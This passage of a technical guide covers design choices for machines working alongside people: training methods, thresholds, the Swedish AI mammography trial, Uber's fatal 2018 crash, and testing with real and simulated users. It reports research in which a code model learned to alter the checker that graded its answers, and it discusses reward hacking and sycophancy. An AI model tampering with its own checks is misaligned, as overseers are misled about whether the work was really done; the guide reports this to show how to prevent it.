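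The rules may not work for larger tasks, where people's choices are harder to describe. The researchers are now testing the rules with up to 12 animals and three herders. Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to find such rules, although one of the learned policies in this experiment still relied on them because it practised with a partner that followed them.

### Imitating people or passing the tests

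A developer can train a language model to fix faulty code by having it imitate programmers' fixes, or by using reinforcement learning with a reward for passing automated tests. Choosing between these methods also changes the objective, and the two tend to fail in opposite ways.

Imitation trains a model to assign higher probability to the tokens (word fragments) in each bug fix written by a person. Nearly every example shows a small change to an existing program, so the model easily learns to make small changes. Learning which change will work is harder, because a correct fix and a wrong one may differ by a single character, such as "<" instead of "<=".

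A reward for passing tests directly encourages a model to get the program right, but a one-character correction and a complete rewrite receive the same reward if both pass. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on this reward learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. A rewrite can be less useful to a programmer than a small correction, because there is more new code to check and the familiar structure may be gone.

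Their method, VARL, combines the two signals. A second model, called a *discriminator*, learns to tell human fixes from the first model's fixes and gives the probability D that a person wrote a particular fix. The reward is

D if the fix passes all the tests, and 0 if it fails.

Suppose the discriminator gives a complete rewrite a D of 0.1 and a small correction a D of 0.6. Each receives its D as the reward if it passes the tests and zero if it fails, however human it looks. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so the first model cannot fool it in the same way for long.

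The researchers trained a model with about 7 billion learned weights on 22,000 faulty programs from coding competitions, and tested it on 500 others. VARL raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65%, roughly the same as training on the test reward alone, and its changes stayed close in size to human fixes. Training on the discriminator's score alone kept the changes small but did not improve accuracy.

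Examples can also protect against a faulty test. In another task, the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return its solution together with the file that checked it, so it could pass by altering the checker. With the test reward alone, the model learned to do this instead of solving the puzzles. With VARL, the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20% to 60%, and it cheated in about 1% of answers. The examples in this task came from another language model, and a tenth of them also cheated. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating becomes common, the discriminator classifies it as typical of the model being trained, and the reward for it falls.

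A more common safeguard is to train a model by imitation first and then penalise it for moving away from that starting point during reinforcement learning. This hardly helped here, as the models still cheated in more than 96% of answers at every penalty strength the researchers tried. The discriminator scores the answer as a whole, but the penalty compares the probabilities of individual word fragments, so it can stay small when a cheating answer uses mostly the usual fragments.

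Multiplying the two signals was important in the puzzle task. Adding them would still give an altered checker a reward of about 1 for passing, even with D near 0, while multiplying them brings the reward near 0. For the code fixes, adding the signals worked about as well, because small changes already looked more human.

VARL needs a test and a good supply of examples, and its training can be unstable. The result also depends on what the discriminator compares. In a story-writing task, the discriminator relied heavily on length when it was given whole stories, but training went better when it was given short descriptions of plot, style and tone. The study measured the size of the code changes, which is only a stand-in for how easily a programmer could review them.

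### What speaks for each method

Hand-written rules are worth trying first when the way people do the task is simple enough to describe. They need no training, and teammates can learn what to expect from them. They also provide a baseline, as the passing rule did in the kitchen with three cooks.

Imitation suits tasks where how the work is done matters and the developer has plenty of good recordings. It is riskier in long tasks, because a small mistake can lead to a situation the recordings never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. For instance, the model that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to imitate human builders completed less of each house in 20 minutes than real people did.

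Ordinary reinforcement learning works best when the result is easy to score and the machine's actions clearly affect the score. If useful actions usually fail at first, the developer should check that the machine has not learned to stay out of the way. The final team score may not reveal this, since a capable person can finish the job alone, but comparing the person's workload with and without the machine would reveal it.

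Separating prediction from planning is a better choice when the machine doesn't know the goal but the developer does during training. This method also needs a believable model of human behaviour and more computation. A packing robot could learn this way from past orders. It would predict the contents of each order from the first items a person picks, then check the prediction against the completed order.

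Other-play and off-belief learning are for partners who cannot agree on anything in advance. Other-play needs a list of what is interchangeable, and off-belief learning needs a simulator that can replay situations with different hidden facts. If the partners can agree beforehand, a written convention may work better than either. In Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to play with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions. The programs scored 12.1 when the model was not given a description of those conventions before writing them, and 20.0 when it was. At the packing bench, someone could simply tell the robot that finished boxes go on the left.

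## Setting thresholds, weights and other parameters

Changing one parameter of a trained machine can alter its behaviour as much as retraining would. For example, a hospital can move a cut-off after training to reflect how serious it considers each kind of error, and a default setting determines how long a language model reasons before it answers. Other parameters control how closely a machine follows human habits, when an alarm sounds, and how much of the work people do. The value that works best when the machine is tested alone can be a poor choice for the team.

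### How closely to follow human play

A machine that plans ahead usually plays better than one that only imitates people, but its partners may not expect its moves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, let the developer choose a point between planning and imitation with a single number. Their method, piKL, starts from an *anchor*, a policy trained to imitate people. It then looks for the policy with the highest

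expected value − λ × (distance from the anchor).

The distance is zero when the machine chooses each action as often as the anchor does, and λ is the price of moving away. In the long run, this gives each action a probability proportional to

human frequency × exp(value/λ).

Suppose people choose a familiar action 90% of the time and a stronger one 10% of the time, and the actions have values of 0 and 1 respectively. At λ = 1, the familiar action has a weight of 0.9 and the stronger one 0.1 × e = 0.27, so the machine picks the stronger action with probability 0.27/1.17 = 0.23. At λ = 0.2, the stronger action's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8, and its probability to 0.94. Changing λ leaves the machine's learned weights and value estimates the same, but a partner who expects the familiar action is right about three times in four at λ = 1 and about one time in 17 at λ = 0.2.

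The formula has the same form as the one for training on ratings, with 1/λ in place of β, but piKL applies it during play, so a developer can change λ without retraining. The right λ depends on the units of value, so a value that works in one task may not work in another. If the same game awarded ten points for the stronger action instead of one, λ = 1 would have the effect that 0.1 has now. The anchor also rules out any action that people never take, however valuable, because its frequency is zero. This prevents some unwelcome surprises, but it also stops the machine from correcting a mistake that everyone makes.

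Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, using a version without messages between players. At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With only a slight pull towards human play (λ = 0.001), it scored about 5% higher than planning without an anchor and was about 6% better at predicting human moves. All its opponents were programs, so the experiment does not show how people would fare with it as an ally.

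In chess, Jacob and colleagues varied a similar weight, which also pulls the machine towards human play when it is high. The weight that best predicted human moves depended on the players' strength. For weaker players, rated about 1100, accuracy was highest at a weight of 5, with 51.3% of moves predicted correctly, and fell to 47.4% at 0.5. For stronger players, rated about 1900, it was highest at a weight of 2, with 54.3% correct. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so a model of them needs more planning.

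Two papers extended the method the following year. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) combined it with reinforcement learning. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied it to the card game Hanabi and tested it in two large experiments with people. The resulting machine did better than one trained only to play well with an imitation model, which is how Carroll and colleagues had trained their best cooking agent. The method needs a large amount of human data to build the anchor. The paper suggests that future versions could adapt the pull towards human play to each partner.

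### An alarm and the person who checks it

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied workplaces such as control rooms and flight decks, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who then decides what to do. They argued that the best threshold for the monitor alone generally differs from the best threshold for the monitor and the person together, because each alarm uses some of the person's limited time and attention.

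Suppose 100 out of 10,000 events are real hazards. With a sensitive threshold, an alarm sounds for 95% of the hazards but also for 5% of the harmless events. This produces 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the alarms are true. With a stricter threshold, the alarm sounds for 80% of the hazards and 0.5% of the harmless events. This produces 80 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% are true.

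If missing a hazard is as bad as 100 false alarms, the sensitive threshold is better when the alarm is judged on its own. Its 5 misses count as 500 false alarms, which brings its total to 995 with the 495 actual false alarms. The stricter threshold's total is about 2,050. Suppose a person then needs two minutes to check each alarm, always reaches the right answer, and picks alarms at random when there are too many to check. The table shows how many of the 100 hazards the team finds.

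| Hazards detected by the alarm | False alarms on harmless events | Total alarms | Found with 20 hours for checks | Found with 8 hours | Found with 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 590 | 95 | 39 | 19 |
| 90% | 2% | 288 | 90 | 75 | 38 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 130 | 80 | 80 | 74 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With 20 hours, the person can check every alarm, and the most sensitive threshold is best. With 8 hours, the person finds fewer than half as many hazards at that threshold as at the one that detects 80% of them, because most of the time goes to checking false alarms. A developer who tested only the alarm would not see this problem.

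Adding a person can also be a reason to lower the threshold. If an alarm shuts down a factory automatically, each false alarm stops production. If a person checks each alarm first, a false one takes only two minutes of their time, so the factory can tolerate more false alarms as long as the person can keep up.

Unlike the person in this example, real people don't treat every alarm alike. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help. Earlier research described in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) found that people adjust to an aid's advice, but by less than they should. In the example, an alarm at the 80% setting raises the chance of a hazard from 1% to 62%, so the person should act on much weaker evidence than usual. Someone who adjusts too little will dismiss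 some true alarms.

A machine's threshold can also influence how readily people raise an alarm. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test in which radiologists read 758 breast X-rays, half of them from women with cancer. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With its support, the radiologists wrongly flagged 53 healthy women, compared with 124 without it, but they found 284 of the 379 cancers instead of 307. They seem to have become less ready to raise an alarm, which would suit ordinary screening better than this test.

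These findings are about imperfect aids in general. They do not show how much someone will discount an alarm after months in which five out of six alarms were false. This probably depends on the job, so developers need to measure it with the people who will use the alarm.

### One radiologist or two

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. A trial with almost 106,000 women tested whether AI could be used to select the examinations that needed a second reading. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

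Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the comparison group. They found 6.4 cancers for every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. The share of healthy women called back for further tests was almost the same in both groups.

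Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Cancers came to light between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in this rate with AI, and it did.

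The cut-off probably explains most of the saving in work, but not the additional cancers detected. Reading fewer images twice should, if anything, lead radiologists to miss more. But the AI also showed them every risk score and marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. It flagged the examinations with the highest scores, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The trial introduced all these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

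In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted the cancers found at each level of risk among about 40,000 women in the AI group. The counts from this interim analysis show why the cut-off was a reasonable choice.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
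| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Suppose a second radiologist finds one more cancer for every ten that the first one finds. The second radiologist would then find one additional cancer in about every 150 readings at a score of 10, every 2,100 at scores of 8 and 9, and every 51,000 at scores of 1 to 7. A programme with enough radiologists might lower the cut-off for a second reading to include scores of 8 and 9, but including the lowest scores would add a lot of work and find very few cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a retrospective study that used the lower cut-off, with one reading for scores of 1 to 7 and two for the rest. This reduced the workload by 32.6% without missing any cancer that screening had originally detected.

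The trial also shows that a cut-off can have a different effect in a new population. The manufacturer had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, but in Sweden only 7.2% scored 10. A clinic that planned its staffing around the manufacturer's figure would have expected about 40% more second readings than it needed. The researchers avoided this problem with the extra flag by choosing its threshold, 9.8, from the scores in their own screening population.

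Lång and colleagues chose to show radiologists the AI's risk scores, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women with the highest scores, which suggests they did not follow the AI blindly, as they could have done. Lång and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on the AI too much as they gain confidence in it.

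### One second before braking

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the settings that governed emergency braking:

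- Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back from braking for one second.
- If the danger remained after that second, the software braked up to those limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.
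- Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Uber introduced the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard again and the human operator could take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

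The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time it reclassified her. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. The delay left only 0.2 seconds. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

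Uber expected the operator to watch the road and the software, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, record unusual events on a tablet, and brake in an emergency. Two people had shared this work until the autumn before the crash. The operator spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and its lack of safeguards against operators becoming inattentive.

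According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But the agency also cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly and notice its failures less often when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had therefore reduced the risk of needless braking by relying on a person to stay alert through long periods when nothing went wrong.

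Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph if it had started braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency. The limit on how quickly braking could increase would have used up most of the remaining time. Uber raised that limit from 5 to 20 after the crash, and the higher limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 to 25 mph. Both figures assume that the software would brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, which its settings did not allow.

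Volvo's emergency braking might have made a greater difference. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Better recognition of pedestrians would have helped even more. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. The settings therefore made the crash more severe, but the main technical failure was that the software recognised the danger so late.

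Uber's delay and the Swedish cut-off both determined how much a team relied on its human members. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every image, and the cut-off added a second radiologist where the risk was highest. If the second missed a cancer, the first might still have caught it. Uber's delay withheld the machine's help when the risk was highest and left the emergency to one person who had received no warning, with nobody else to brake if that person didn't. A developer should therefore check what happens if the person does nothing.

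### Finding a value and recording who can change it

A developer can compare values with a *sweep*, which means trying a range of settings and measuring the team's result at each one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the measures before looking at any results. They should cover each kind of error and the work left to people. For an alarm, these might be the hazards the team finds, the false alarms and the hours spent on checks.
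2. Run the full range on recorded cases. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* did this for a three-dimensional form of breast X-ray. The researchers varied an AI's cut-off continuously from 0 to 10 and counted the readings, the women called back and the cancers found. They then examined two cut-offs more closely, one that kept the workload the same as in ordinary screening and one that reduced it slightly while finding clearly more cancers.
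3. Test the two or three most promising values with real people. Recorded cases cannot show whether people will ignore a frequent alarm or pay less attention when alarms are rare.
4. Decide in advance what result would stop the test. The Swedish researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women had joined, and could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The usual rate was about 5.
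5. Record the chosen value, the reason for it, the conditions of the test and who may change it.

Some parameters need to be tested in combination because the effect of one depends on the value of another. If Uber had varied only the delay, it might have concluded that the delay hardly mattered, because the limit on how fast braking could increase would have hidden most of the benefit of shortening it. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since five values for each of four parameters give 625 combinations. The developer can start with parameters that affect the same action, such as those that control braking.

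When a machine is already in use, changing its settings in small steps is safer than changing them suddenly. After the crash, Uber shortened the delay gradually and tested the effect before removing it. It reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. But by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph, so the same settings might cause more false alarms at 45 mph.

People who know why a value was chosen can tell when to review it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of studies that used AI to read breast X-rays, found that some researchers chose a cut-off to meet a target, such as removing about half of the examinations from the workload, while others used a value fixed on data from elsewhere or the manufacturer's default. A cut-off chosen to match the number of available radiologists needs revising when staff leave, even if the software and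 the patients stay the same. One copied from another hospital needs checking against local patients before it is used.

Who may change a parameter can depend on the direction of the change. At the packing bench, the packer could be allowed to increase the robot's minimum distance at any time, since the worst result is a slower shift. Reducing it below the tested value could injure someone, so that should require a new test and approval from the person responsible for safety.

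## Testing with real people and tracing a mismatch to its cause

Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so developers usually start by testing with a program in the person's place. A machine can pass all of these tests and still be a poor teammate. When people complain, the developer has to work out which of the four design choices caused the problem, or whether people expected the machine to do something else.

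### Four kinds of test

Kang and colleagues put their cooking agents through four kinds of test, each of which can miss a different problem.

| Test partner | What a good score shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the machine | The machine can do the task with a partner that shares its habits | Conventions that nobody else shares |
| A separately trained machine (cross-play) | The machine does not depend on conventions from one training run | Habits that such machines share but people do not |
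| A human model or simulated user | The machine copes with the behaviour that the model reproduces | Anything people do that the model does not |
| Real people | The machine works with these people on this task | Other people, rare events and the effects of long use |

Tests with machine partners can understate how much two machines' scores will differ with people. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues collected published scores for the card game. A self-play machine and the other-play machine both averaged about 24 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves. In cross-play they averaged 21.1 and 22.5, a gap of 1.4 points. With the people in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 6.6 points.

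These scores come from different papers, and each human score is based on a few games. Still, a high cross-play score seems to be weak evidence of how well an agent will do with people. Simmons and colleagues have planned a human study, partly to check whether cross-play and human results rank agents in the same order.

Human models have gaps too. Liang and colleagues report that a standard imitation model covers only some of the ways people play Overcooked. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tested four Hanabi models trained only to imitate human players. When playing with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% to 76% of games. Four stronger human models, which did not rely on imitation alone, scored zero in fewer than 1%. A developer who tests a machine with a weak human model may therefore blame the machine for the model's failures. But rarely scoring zero doesn't show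 that the stronger models play like people, since any competent player would do the same.

### Simulated users

Researchers usually test language-model agents with another language model told to act as a customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead had 451 people play the customer on 165 airline and retail tasks, and kept the agent the same. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose models as the customer, up to 77.8%.

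The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give names and order numbers at once, and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. When the researchers used their findings to write a prompt asking GPT-5-mini for more realistic behaviour, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

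Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, based on five runs with a simulated user. The simulated average was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% the same agent achieved with people in the United States, but there were large errors in both directions at particular success rates. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%.

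Some of this difference may be chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. Other results do not have this problem. Across all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a test with one simulated customer would not have revealed.

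Simulated users also tend to accept an agent's terms easily after a refusal (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *UserLM-R1*), so a test with them could make a pushy agent look successful.

Another option is to replay real people's messages and change only the machine's reply. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used this approach to study people learning the board game Othello with an AI assistant. Giving simulated players examples of human messages had raised a measure of stylistic similarity from 0.88 to 0.97, but they still behaved differently from real people, for instance by naming exact squares more often. Replay keeps the human side authentic for one turn, but it cannot show how the person would have responded to the new reply.

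Even in tests with real people, an automatic score can differ from their judgement. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the score checked whether the customer database ended in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either can be wrong. A customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record, and the check may reject a solution that the customer was happy with.

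Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. That seems sensible, as long as the participants include the kinds of people who will use the agent.

### Good scores and disliked partners

The developer also has to decide what to measure. Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with the other-play machine and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules, without telling them which was which. Scores with the two partners did not differ reliably, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every question, including those about trust and how well they understood its intentions. Participants disliked the other-play machine even when the team scored well, according to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Artificial intelligence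 is smart, but does it play well with others?*

In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, the same group (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for measures that predict such ratings. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two machines from a set of eight. One of the eight moved at random. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them a reason to value a partner who helped them score. Afterwards they rated each machine's teamwork, predictability and trustworthiness, among other things, and the researchers summed the answers into one rating.

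The table shows how closely each measure followed that rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | All eight machines | Without the random one |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Machine's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Machine's score with others trained by the same method | – | 0.23 |
| Machine's score with unrelated machines | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
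| Variety of the machine's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Coordination between the two players' actions | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the machine discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

With the random machine excluded, the team's score explains only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared). Variety and coordination explain more, but still only about a tenth. Most of these measures have one value per machine rather than one per game, so they take only seven values across the remaining machines. Some other quality that varied among those seven could have produced the same correlations, so the results suggest what to examine in a new machine but don't show which behaviour to reward.

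Plainly inferior moves seem to have annoyed people. Discarding a card when the available information shows it is playable is worse than playing it, whatever the partner does. Each additional percentage point of such discards among a machine's actions was associated with a rating 9 points lower, on a scale with a maximum of 35. That figure extrapolates beyond the data, because none of the seven machines made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its actions.

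Participants could also press a button after a questionable move, which gave more direct evidence. In 43% of the presses that followed a card played by the machine, the machine already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. Even so, machines that made this mistake more often did not reliably receive lower ratings.

The 2021 study found a clear preference for SmartBot, the rule-based partner, over the other-play machine. In 2025, the two received similar ratings, although the paper describes this as support for the earlier result. Machines trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. People in the 2021 experiment were therefore probably reacting to how one learned machine played, not to learned machines in general.

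A developer who wants to ask people about their partner can reuse tested questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed rating scales with data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based machine and a trained one.

### Comparing the team with its best member

A test with people also needs to compare the team with the person alone and with the machine alone. Otherwise, a developer may credit the team with a result that one member would have achieved alone.

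In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. The losses were on tasks that involved making decisions, and results were more promising on tasks that involved creating content. Teams tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the person and to do worse when it was the machine.

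*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update, covers far more studies, including many of generative AI. It expresses each difference in standard deviations, which makes results comparable across tasks with different scoring.

| Team compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| The better of person and machine | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

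If the better partner averages 80 points alone, with a standard deviation of 10, a difference of −0.35 would put the team at 76.5. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow this stricter comparison, because most of the experiments did not test the machine alone.

The averages do not predict well how any one team will perform, because about 94% of the variation in the update's stricter comparison reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a result opposite to the average, since people who answered questions with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. However, GPT-4o is much weaker than current models, and people may add less to a machine that is nearly always right.

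### Three faults behind one complaint

The same complaint can arise from a flawed reward, a wrongly learned goal or a person's mistaken belief.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training reward without achieving what the reward's designers wanted. The model in Damani and colleagues' experiment did this when it altered its answer checker, and the packing robot does it when it takes all the small boxes. Sycophancy can also be reward hacking if the reward favours flattery.

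In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is sound, but the machine learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a machine on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the machine usually ran past it to the right-hand end.

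An *expectation mismatch* is a difference between what a person believes the machine will do and what it does. It can occur even when the machine is pursuing exactly the goal the person intends. For example, the robot's rule gives heavy boxes to the packer, but she thinks the robot takes whichever box is closest. When a heavy box is closest to the robot, each leaves it for the other and it doesn't get packed.

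The developer can distinguish the first two by applying the training reward to the cases that people complained about. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for every order that is complete when the next van leaves. In training, the next van's orders were always on the nearest shelf, and the robot packed 15 of them an hour for 150 points. After the warehouse swaps the shelves, the robot packs 12 orders an hour for a later van and only 3 for the next one, so it earns 30 points. The reward correctly gives this behaviour a low score, which means the robot is not exploiting the reward, since reward hacking would have kept the score high.

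The robot still packs 15 orders an hour, which suggests that its score is low because it learned to empty the nearest shelf instead of serving the next van, not because it lost its skill. The remedy is to train it with the orders on different shelves. Changing the reward would probably achieve little, since the old one already penalises the mistake.

To detect a mistaken belief, the developer can pause the work at intervals and ask people what the machine will do next. If they predict it correctly and still object, the machine's behaviour is the problem. If they predict wrongly but would have been content with the action had they expected it, their belief is the more likely cause.

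People correct such beliefs more easily when they can see the results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Teams did somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences may explain the pattern. Still, a test without feedback could make a machine look worse than it would after a few weeks of ordinary use.

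### Changing one choice at a time

Once the developer has ruled out a mistaken belief, an experiment can show which design choice matters:

1. Turn the complaint into something to count, such as dropped boxes per hour, and measure it with real people.
2. Train the original design several times from different random starting points. The spread between these machines shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.
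3. Pick the most likely choice from the signs in the table below.
4. Change that choice and keep the other three fixed, along with the task and the mix of people.
5. Compare the result with the spread from step 2. Then restore the old version and check that the problem returns.
6. Test the two most promising changes together, in case each depends on the other.

| Sign | Choice to test first | What to change |
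|---|---|---|
| The score is high but teammates are unhappy | Objective | Add a term for what they find missing, then retrain |
| The machine fails only with unfamiliar partners or cases | Training data | Add such partners or cases, then retrain |
| Separately trained copies cannot cooperate | Learning method | Retrain with a method that avoids arbitrary conventions |
| The behaviour shifts when someone moves a number without retraining | Parameter | Try a range of values with people |

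The objective in Simmons and colleagues' spacecraft game was faulty because it gave the same reward for landing anywhere on the ground, whereas people aim for the pad between the flags. An agent could therefore earn the full landing reward for a landing that its partner would consider a failure. The researchers added a penalty for landing outside the target zone, which increased from 25 points just outside the zone to 100 at the edge of the screen.

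*Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (2020) shows what a mismatch caused by training data looks like. Canaan, Gao and colleagues trained machines with the same learning method but different practice partners. Most of the machines played well only with the partners they had met in training, but training with one partner led to a machine that played well with a much wider range of partners.

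*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) gives an extreme case of a mismatch caused by the learning method. Machines from separate runs of the same training scored barely above zero when they played together, although each did well with copies of itself. Other-play, a later training method, removed most of that problem.

Parameters are the easiest choice to test because changing them leaves the learned weights the same. One example is the strength of the pull towards human play in Jacob and colleagues' method.

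### Where the signs mislead

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found a case where training data caused an assistant to score well but leave users unimpressed. Such a mismatch would normally suggest a fault in the objective. They trained several copies of a small assistant with the same reward, judges and learning method, and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a person. Another was the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots.

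| Version of the assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with a simulator that neither had met | Preferred by people to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 51% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58% |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator. But the 283 people who compared replies side by side while writing were about as likely to prefer the original assistant as the one trained with that simulator. Much of that assistant's gain apparently came from learning what works with one cooperative partner. Testing with the unfamiliar simulator, which had also learned from real messages, revealed the difference between the two trained assistants without new human testing. A developer who rewrote the reward after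 seeing the 51% would have changed the wrong thing first.

A problem that seems to come from the training data can also come from the objective. The machine that spoiled tomato soups in Yu and colleagues' kitchen seemed to need more varied partners, but adding partners would not have helped without also changing the partners' reward.

In self-play, the learning method supplies the practice partners, so a failure in cross-play could be due to either the method or the partners. Other-play changes the method and fictitious co-play changes the partners, and each makes machines better at working with partners they haven't trained with. If both work, the developer can choose the one that takes fewer resources without deciding which was the "real" cause.

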